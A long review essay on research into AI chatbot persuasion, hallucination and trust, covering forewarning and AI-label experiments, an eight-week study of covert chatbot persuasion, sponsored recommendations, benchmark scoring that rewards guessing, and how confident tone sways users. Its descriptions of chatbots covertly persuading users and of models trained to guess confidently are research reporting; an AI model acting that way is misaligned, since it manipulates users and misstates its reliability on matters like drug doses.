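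Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, which showed people a campaign chatbot's instructions, gives some idea of how forewarning works. People who had read the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported arguing more against the chatbot in their heads, by 0.49 points, and felt colder toward it, but they were not significantly angrier. This looks more like careful thought than irritation at being manipulated. However, the researchers measured these reactions after measuring opinions, so the experiment can't show that arguing back caused the resistance.

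A warning can make people less easily persuaded by a chatbot without revealing what that chatbot has been told to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models "sometimes make honest mistakes" but can also have other motives, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the model would argue for to the warning made no significant difference.

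The warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in generative AI. That is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust everything a chatbot wrote would lead them to reject good information too. But the warning mentioned both honest mistakes and motives, so the experiment can't show whether people became wary of error or of manipulation.

### When a warning makes little difference

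Forewarning doesn't always work so well. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI system that argued against it. Their belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, and by 9.1 points when they were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. That difference could easily be due to chance. The warning may still have had some effect, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. But the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that the warned group kept half or more of the standard effect, so a reduction as large as the one in the British experiment is unlikely.

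The model's evidence mattered much more. When told to persuade without facts or reasoning, the model lowered belief by only 3.8 points. This suggests why the results differ. Knowing that a speaker wants to persuade you is a good reason to suspect she has left something out, but it doesn't refute a fact she has given you. The missing arguments may be decisive on a political question with good arguments on both sides, but they probably aren't on a conspiracy theory that the evidence clearly contradicts.

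A financial experiment is more worrying. In Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when a bank appeared to provide it and participants learned of the bank's interest.

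The results may differ from those of the British experiment because people learned different things. Everyone in the British experiment knew about the campaign, but reading the chatbot's instructions made people more resistant. Similarly, people can know that a bank has an interest without knowing that its chatbot will recommend the worse fund because of it. This is only a guess, since the two experiments differed in many other ways. If it is right, telling people who profits from a chatbot won't protect them unless they also understand how that affects its answers.

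### Labels that identify an AI author

A label saying that an AI system wrote a message might lower people's guard, as overhearing a message can, if they think machines have no wish to persuade. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which users resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot, because they saw chatbots as less biased and more informative than people, and as having less persuasive intent. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes related experiments by Lu and Tormala. People were more willing to seek out and share counterarguments they thought an AI had written, and were less hostile to the other side afterwards.

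People can be open to a message without being persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that labels did not significantly affect persuasion, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them, even though 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

Earlier studies give a more negative picture of AI labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI, rather than a health authority, had written them. But asking people how persuasive a message is doesn't measure whether it changed their minds, since a reader may think less of an argument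 because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

A label may matter more in conversation, where people can answer back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

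In Tomaino's explanation, participants didn't argue back because they thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. This has little to do with trust. It also differs from the argument about overhearing, in which the listener relaxes because he sees no attempt to persuade him. Here the AI argued openly for the opposite view.

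It isn't clear how widely this applies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment in which a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. It concerned conspiracy beliefs, which people may defend against anyone, whereas few people feel strongly about when to exercise. In the British experiment, the label was also redundant, and nearly 30% of participants who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

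### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A large field experiment seems to show that a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues openly than when it hides its aim, the opposite of what we would expect if people resist persuasion when they notice it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

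Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 21. The gap is smaller in standard deviations, a measure of how much opinions vary between people. The shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation was about ten times as effective.

This comparison doesn't show that hiding a motive makes an argument weaker, because the two chatbots differed in more than concealment. The covert one had to wait for the user to bring up economic policy, which many people may rarely discuss with a chatbot, while the open one raised the topic with everyone. A covert persuader may also have to argue more gently to avoid detection, and some of its effect could fade over eight weeks.

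A rough calculation shows how much exposure could matter. If hidden argument were twice as persuasive as the same amount of open argument, and its effect grew in proportion to how much of it people read, a full hidden conversation would move opinions by 0.72 standard deviations. The observed shift of 0.034 would then mean that the average user had read only about a twentieth of a conversation's worth of argument in eight weeks. The experiment is therefore compatible with hidden intent giving a considerable advantage or none at all.

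To isolate the effect of concealment, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it. The British experiment came close to this, and its chatbot moved opinions about twice as far when people had not seen the instructions. Hiding the aim therefore seems to help the persuader a great deal when the conversation takes place, but the field experiment shows that a persuader who has to wait for the right conversation may achieve very little.

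Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise contrasts AI's success against champion debaters in a study with the lack of evidence that it persuades people in everyday life. But politics may be an unusually hard case for a covert persuader, because it has to find a way to raise the subject. Hidden sponsorship in shopping advice, which Salvi and colleagues studied, doesn't face this obstacle, because someone who asks a chatbot which book to choose has already raised the subject. The man with the bad back does the same when he asks how much paracetamol he can take.

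## Errors nobody intended, and what people conclude from them

A chatbot with no sponsor and no instructions to persuade anyone can still give the man a wrong dose. Researchers call a fluent statement by a language model a hallucination when it is false or has no basis. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

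Nobody gains when a language model gets a birthday wrong, so a motive doesn't explain the error. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models make such errors because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn, and because the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing.

### Facts that follow no pattern

During pre-training, a model learns patterns in text. Spelling has many patterns, so models rarely misspell words. But a person's birthday doesn't follow from anything else about him, and a model can learn it only from a text that states it. Many texts give Einstein's birthday, so models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

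Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be wrong about such facts, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her future sightings will be of species she has never seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

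Their more general result compares writing true statements with recognizing them. A model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a true-or-false test by counting a statement as true when its probability is above some cut-off. If half the statements on the test are true and half are random errors, then:

errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × errors on the test − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For birthdays it is close to zero, because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ (delta) measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and pre-training tends to keep it small. On birthdays the model has never seen, it can do no better than chance, so it gets about half of the test wrong. Doubling that gives an error rate close to one, so nearly every birthday it gives for these people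 will be wrong.

Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also be very bad at predicting text, which is why pre-training doesn't produce such a program.

The proof assumes all the training text is true, but real training text contains mistakes, and models sometimes repeat them. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. If those documents were Wikipedia, a model would count as hallucinating when it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacks, but not when it repeated one of Wikipedia's errors.

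Models also make errors on questions that involve no rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. The model processes text in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than in letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

If this account is right, a current chatbot should rarely get the paracetamol limit wrong, because many leaflets and websites state it. The man would be in more danger if he asked about an obscure drug.

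### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. However, developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this scoring in nine of the ten popular tests they examined. A guess can only help on such a test, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

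The remedy they propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average:

p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). For answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. One that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points, so "I don't know" is better. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, and a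 penalty of 0 removes it.

Special tests for hallucination already penalize wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues think a few such tests will achieve little as long as the best-known tests reward guessing. Their explanation also makes it harder to say that these errors have no motive behind them. Nobody wants the model to state a wrong birthday, but companies do want high scores, and training for high scores favours models that guess.

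### How often models were wrong in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

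Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) drops the questions that had become too easy. In its autumn 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score. The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers that the published figures imply, and how the two models would score under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
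|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that guesses more scores higher, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The last column is only an illustration, since either model might answer fewer questions if the instructions included a larger penalty.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and measures how often the model answered those wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, although fewer than 5% of all its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%.

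*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which also answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly. But newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that although Claude Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5, its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the score.

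These questions are hard, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. The error rate also depends on the task. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for code and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. The best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024.

The wording of a question can also affect how often a model is wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked several older, freely downloadable models about concepts its researchers had made up. The models were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what something means implies that it exists. The models that were best at declining these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts.

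Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity reports that many answers were accurate, but that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

### What one wrong answer should teach

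Suppose a source recommends cream A to a man who later learns that cream B was the one that worked. How much should he blame deceit, and how much ignorance?

The earlier source deceives 30% of the time and, when honest, knows the answer 90% of the time (m = 0.3, c = 0.9). When B works, the source recommends A out of deceit with probability 0.3, and because of an unlucky honest guess with probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.035. The probability that a wrong recommendation is due to deceit is therefore 0.3/0.335, or about 90%. If the source never deceives (m = 0), all its wrong recommendations are due to ignorance.

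This affects how much the error should lower the man's opinion of what the source knows. Suppose he thinks *c* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, for an average of 0.70. If the source never deceives, one wrong recommendation should lower that average to 0.57. If it deceives 30% of the time, the average should fall only to 0.67, because deceit is the more likely explanation. An error should therefore lower his estimate of the source's competence more when there is no motive behind it.

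One such error, though, should only lower his probability that the honest source's next recommendation is right from 0.85 to 0.78.

The calculation assumes that the source is equally knowledgeable about every question, which isn't true of a language model. If its errors cluster on rarely mentioned facts, a made-up birthday for an obscure person gives little reason to doubt its answer about the paracetamol limit. After an error, the man should lower his trust mostly for questions of the same kind.

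### How children and adults respond to mistakes

Children seem to see mistakes by people and machines differently. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed videos of a human and a robot naming objects to 111 children aged three to six. When the human was unreliable, children thought she was doing things on purpose, but they did not think this of an unreliable robot. By the calculation above, they should have taken the robot's errors as stronger evidence of ignorance. The children preferred to learn new words from whichever had been accurate, but they generally liked the robot more, and its mistakes did not necessarily make them like it less.

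In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) varied the reason a partner gave for its errors. In their game, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults guessed which of three made-up words named a strange object. A human or robot partner guessed first, and was right four times and then wrong four times. After each error, some partners said they had made a mistake, some added an apology, and others laughed and said they had given the wrong word on purpose.

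The table shows how many participants chose the partner's word. Someone choosing at random would pick it 33% of the time. The ranges cover the six combinations of partner and reaction.

| Errors so far | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

After two errors, children were less likely to follow a partner who had misled them on purpose than one who had made honest mistakes. Adults recognized the deliberate partner's bad intentions but followed both kinds of partner at similar rates. Overall, people made little distinction between humans and robots. The main exception was that six- and seven-year-olds trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic human. The finer differences need replication because each group had only 28 people and the researchers had not planned the main analyses in advance.

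The adults were sensible to keep following an honest partner after one error, because the partner had been right four times out of five and a participant guessing alone would be right one time in three. Even after three errors, the partner had a better record than chance, unless something had changed partway through the game. The adults who kept following a partner who boasted of misleading them were too forgiving of deceit, though some may have treated the boast as part of the game.

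### Repairing trust after an error

An explanation can change how people divide the blame. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students carried out scouting missions in a virtual landscape. Their partner, a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and used a sensor to avoid explosives. Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. In one mission the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

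Before hearing any explanation, students lowered their ratings of the partner's ability by 1.8 points on a five-point scale and their ratings of its benevolence by 0.8. Both ratings fell for the robot as well as the human. People may therefore begin to doubt a machine's goodwill after a failure, even without evidence of a bad motive.

The explanations then had opposite effects on the partner's benevolence rating. After the partner blamed its sensor, the rating rose from 3.1 back to its starting level of 3.8. After the partner said it had chosen speed, the rating fell from 3.2 to 2.7, although the partner had been pursuing the mission's goals rather than its own.

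The ratings of ability are more surprising, because they rose from 2.4 to 3.0 once the students learned that the error was honest. The students should then have blamed the error entirely on a lack of ability, which would have lowered the rating further. Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting the failure worked like an apology, and that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. But the rating also rose after the other explanation, from 2.4 to 2.8. Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without one as the shock wore off.

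If an admission does restore trust in ability, that is a problem for chatbot users. A person who apologizes may take more care next time, but a chatbot's apology doesn't change its weights, so the chatbot is just as likely to make the same mistake in its next conversation.

### Why one lie counts for more than one blunder

In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people draw different conclusions from bad behaviour depending on whether they are judging honesty or skill. People expect a dishonest person to tell the truth whenever it suits her, but expect an honest person hardly ever to lie, so one lie is stronger evidence about someone's honesty than one true statement. For skill, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a chess master sometimes loses through tiredness, but a beginner doesn't play like a master by accident.

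The cream example shows that this can be good reasoning. Suppose the source now has a 0.3 probability of being a committed deceiver who always recommends A, and that an honest source still knows the answer 90% of the time. After one false recommendation, the probability that the source is a deceiver rises to 0.90. The man's belief in its next recommendation of A should fall from 0.74 to 0.52, whereas the honest source's blunder lowered his belief only from 0.85 to 0.78. The lie lowers his belief more because it is evidence of a policy that would affect every later answer.

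The same difference may affect how people win back trust. In experiments published in 2004, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant who was responsible for an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the candidate was accused of breaking them on purpose. An apology confirms the accusation, which does more damage when one act is enough to show bad character. Kox and colleagues note that some studies of robots have found the same pattern and others the reverse.

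People's assumptions about skill don't fit language models very well. A student who solves a very hard mathematics problem can almost certainly solve easy ones, but a model that solves the same problem may still make up someone's date of birth. People who see one brilliant answer and treat later errors as lapses will overestimate what the model knows.

### When people forgive too much or too little

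In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. Participants in their experiments could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had watched the model make errors overreacted to them and were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen that it was more accurate than the person.

Some of the research that Kox and colleagues review suggests that people expect machines to be perfect and so find their errors more disappointing. Another explanation is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results, so an honest human who makes a mistake can point to her good intentions, but a machine's error has no such excuse. Other studies in the review found no difference in initial trust between humans and machines, or found that people overestimated the human instead.

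Flanagan and colleagues found no such aversion, and they cite an experiment in which adults followed a robot during an emergency evacuation despite its earlier errors. They also cite work showing that adults are slower than children to stop relying on inaccurate humans, so this persistence isn't limited to machines. Most of this research concerns robots and forecasting programs, which people may treat differently from chatbots.

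Lawyers provide a less controlled example of reliance on chatbots. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, a court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases. Part of the increase could reflect wider use of AI or a more thorough search. The count shows that many lawyers relied on citations they could have looked up, but not whether they had seen a chatbot make such errors before.

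Whether people are too forgiving depends partly on their alternatives and on how much harm an error would do. The participants who abandoned the statistical model switched to something worse, whereas the lawyers could have easily and reliably checked the citation. If an error would do nine times as much harm as a right answer would do good, a source needs to be at least 90% likely to be right, the same threshold as on a test with a penalty of 9. The 0.78 that the honest source deserves after one error is enough for choosing a film but too low for choosing a drug dose.

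People are therefore likely to punish honest errors too harshly when they see each error and the machine is still better than the alternative. They are likely to forgive too readily when an apology reassures them, or when they skip an easy check even though the stakes are high.

Both reactions require people to notice the error. In the word game, a buzzer sounded after every wrong answer, and nobody on the scouting mission could miss the explosion. A chatbot's wrong answer comes with no such signal and is often worded as confidently as a right one. A man who takes too much paracetamol for a few days on a chatbot's advice may feel no different at first, and he may go on trusting the chatbot because he doesn't know the advice was wrong.

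## Confidence as a sign of knowledge

A listener who can't check an answer can still notice how sure the speaker sounds. If one colleague says "four grams, definitely" and another says "eight, I think", most people will believe the first. Psychologists call this habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. It works well when speaker and listener want the same outcome, and when the speaker has something to lose by sounding surer than she is. A chatbot seems to meet the first condition, because it shows no sign of wanting anything the listener doesn't. But it doesn't meet the second, because its training sets its tone and it loses nothing by being wrong.

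### Why people defer to a more confident partner

In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen derived the heuristic from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Both would enjoy the same one more, but would rather eat at the worse one than fail to agree and miss the meal. Only one friend has heard anything about the food, so she will probably argue for her choice more confidently, and the other does best to give way even if she never gives her reasons.

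Under the model's assumptions, speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know, and listeners find a claim persuasive in proportion to how confidently it is stated. Thomas and McFadyen proved that partners who behave this way and have the same preferences reliably reach the best joint decision.

Deferring to the more confident person makes sense when both people's confidence matches their accuracy, but it can fail when it doesn't. Suppose two friends have to choose between cream A and cream B, only one of which works, and each friend has separate evidence. One is 90% sure of A and the other is 60% sure of B. If both figures are accurate and the odds were even at the start, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) = 6, so A works with probability 0.86 and the less confident friend should defer. But if the first friend says "90%" about things she gets right only 55% of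 the time, the odds fall to about 0.81 and the probability to 0.45, so they should buy cream B.

Common interest gives the first friend a reason to avoid this mistake, since she will be using the cream too. In an example from Pulford and colleagues, a used-car dealer has no such reason. He may know far more about the car than the customer, but his confidence persuades few people because they can see that he wants to sell it.

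A source with no visible stake looks more like the friend than the dealer. But a source can have no conflict of interest with the person it advises and still not share that person's interests. The friend has to live with a bad choice, whereas the plain chatbot won't be harmed by bad advice about paracetamol.

### Pairs in which one partner knew more

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic in three experiments with pairs of students. Both partners saw the same options, but one had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and nobody told them whose was better. In the first experiment, they matched a police-style composite portrait to one of nine photographs. In the other two, they judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. They talked for a few minutes and then each wrote down an answer. The table shows how confident they felt afterwards, out of 100, and how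 often each partner's view prevailed.

| Experiment | Confidence: strong evidence | Confidence: weak evidence | Strong evidence prevailed | Weak evidence prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (56 students) | 70 | 57 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes (82 students) | 84 | 68 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, in person or by text (78 students) | 82 | 71 | 85% | 10% |

In the second experiment, pairs stood to earn more if one partner deferred to the other. Each partner earned 40p if both chose the right shape, 20p if both chose the wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. In a pilot study, people judging the shapes alone chose correctly 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence. At those rates, each partner would earn about 38p per round if the pair always followed the better-informed partner, 31p if it always followed the other partner, and 20p if both stuck to their own answers.

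The confidence heuristic was weaker with faces, perhaps because the partners could discuss details such as eyebrows and earrings instead of comparing how sure they felt. In the third experiment, the heuristic worked as well by instant message as in person, so people don't need to hear or see someone to detect their confidence.

The clearest signal was who suggested an answer first. Partners with strong evidence suggested one first on 73% of trials. But students who often went first also tended to prevail when their evidence was weak, so the signal could mislead. It is even less informative in a conversation with a chatbot, because the user asks the question and the chatbot proposes an answer whether or not it has good grounds for one.

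### The same game with a reason to mislead

People use confidence differently when their interests conflict. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025), pairs judged the same kind of shapes, but a player could win £60 by being the only one to choose correctly and £30 if both did. The better-informed player opened with the right answer on 63% of trials, opened with a lie on 6%, and let her partner suggest an answer first on the remaining 31%.

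Players who opened with a lie and stuck to it averaged £54, compared with £36 for those who were honest throughout. Listeners were more suspicious than they needed to be, and rejected honest players' correct answers about a fifth of the time.

The researchers interpret waiting as feigned doubt, meant to make the partner trust her own worse guess. This may explain some of the waiting, but the better-informed partner also let the other suggest first on 27% of trials in the earlier experiment, where hiding the answer could only cost both players money. Much of the waiting was therefore probably innocent, and the outright lies are better evidence of deception.

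### The appeal of overconfident advisers

An adviser is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches her accuracy, so that she is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme estimates than his record justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. His confidence made him seem more knowledgeable, and in the last experiment it also made students think he had been right more often.

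Karmarkar and Tormala reported an exception in 2010. They found that certainty made non-experts more persuasive, whereas experts were more persuasive when they admitted some doubt. A 2024 replication of one of their experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, did not find this pattern among 1,018 people. Certainty made the recommendation slightly more persuasive overall, by 0.18 standard deviations, and expertise did not reliably change the effect. For non-experts alone, though, the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

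A speaker's confidence matters more to listeners who are unsure themselves. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026), Americans estimated how many animals were in a picture, saw another person's estimate and confidence, and could then revise their own. When participants were unsure, they moved further toward a confident person's estimate than toward an unconfident person's, by 12% of the distance between their own estimate and the other person's. When they were confident, the difference was 5%. The pattern was similar but weaker when they predicted state results in the 2020 presidential election. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which is when a confident tone has the most influence.

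### What keeps confident people honest

If speakers always benefited from sounding sure, everyone would do it and confidence would soon stop being a sign of knowledge. Colin Vullioud and colleagues argued in 2017 that confidence stays informative because it works as a commitment. A speaker who sounds sure gives listeners grounds to trust her less if she turns out to be wrong. Bluffing is therefore riskier than hedging, and listeners have some reason to believe a speaker who takes that risk.

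In experiments published in 2007 and 2008, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had participants read about eyewitnesses who made errors. An error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. The researchers proposed that people assume a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy until they learn otherwise.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with money at stake. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then change their guess. The researchers invented the advisers, making some about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong. Participants learned the true weight each time.

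People rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones when the advisers had been right (4.00 versus 3.67 on a five-point scale), but less credible when they had been wrong (2.23 versus 2.84). The commitment account predicts this penalty for confident errors, but the penalty affected the advisers' reputation more than their influence. People followed inaccurate advisers less, but how much less did not clearly depend on the advisers' confidence.

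The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out if the adviser had been right. Some learned this for free, some had to pay one lottery ticket each time, and some could not find out. The table shows how far people moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
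|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| One lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

With free feedback, the difference in influence between confident and hesitant advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, confident advisers had far more influence, and it made no difference whether they were right.

The most worrying result was that 35% of people with a confident adviser paid for feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence therefore makes listeners less likely to do the check that would expose a bluff. The man with the bad back could find the right dose on the leaflet in a minute, but he has less reason to look when a chatbot sounds certain.

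Feedback doesn't always stop people from treating confidence as a sign of knowledge either. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 46 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven openly artificial advisers. Although participants saw the right answer after every trial, they still gave extra weight to advisers with higher average confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

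Zonca and colleagues' result may differ from Sah and colleagues' because the advisers were harder to judge. People soon notice when an adviser is wrong five times in a row, but Zonca and colleagues' advisers were right a little under half the time on average. Most real sources are also right about some things and wrong about others. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants each adviser's accuracy and average confidence in advance, but participants still did not make full use of this information.

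These participants trusted the artificial advisers too little overall. They gave the advice an average weight of 36%, but it deserved 50% because the advisers were about as accurate as the participants. People can therefore trust machines too little in general and still trust the wrong machine more because it sounds confident.

### When confidence counts against a speaker

People interpret a forecaster's confidence differently depending on how reflective they are. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured reflectiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, presumably because they thought a competent forecaster would know how uncertain stock prices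 or sports results are.

This scepticism disappeared when the situation suggested that certainty was reasonable, so it can only partly protect a chatbot's user. A question about the maximum dose of a common drug obviously has a definite answer, and even a reflective person would expect a competent source to state it without hedging. A confident wrong answer would therefore not seem odd.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Advisers could seem more expert even after lowering their average confidence, provided they varied it more. This cue is sensible because someone who is equally sure of everything is probably not paying attention to what she knows. A user could apply it to a chatbot by asking a few questions that nobody could answer and checking whether it sounds less confident.

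### A tone set by training

A person's confidence is informative because she usually feels less sure when she knows less and because bluffing may damage her reputation. Neither reason reliably holds for a language model. Human raters' preferences help to set its tone, and a rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may still prefer one that sounds assured. The model also has no reputation of its own to protect. The company behind it could lose customers, but only if they notice the errors, and a user who asks about a drug dose usually gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, like one group of participants in Sah and colleagues' research.

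The probabilities a language model computes can indicate how likely its answer is to be right. Earlier research cited in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that on multiple-choice questions these probabilities match the model's accuracy reasonably well. But users normally see only the words of the answer, not the probabilities.

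Steyvers and colleagues looked for two resulting problems. The "calibration gap" is the difference in how closely the model's internal confidence and users' confidence in the model match its accuracy. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well the model and its users can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In an invented example, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while someone who reads its explanation puts the probability at 0.95.

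The researchers measured a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions by the probability it gave to each option. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They then showed the questions and the model's explanations to people, who estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50–63% of them correctly.

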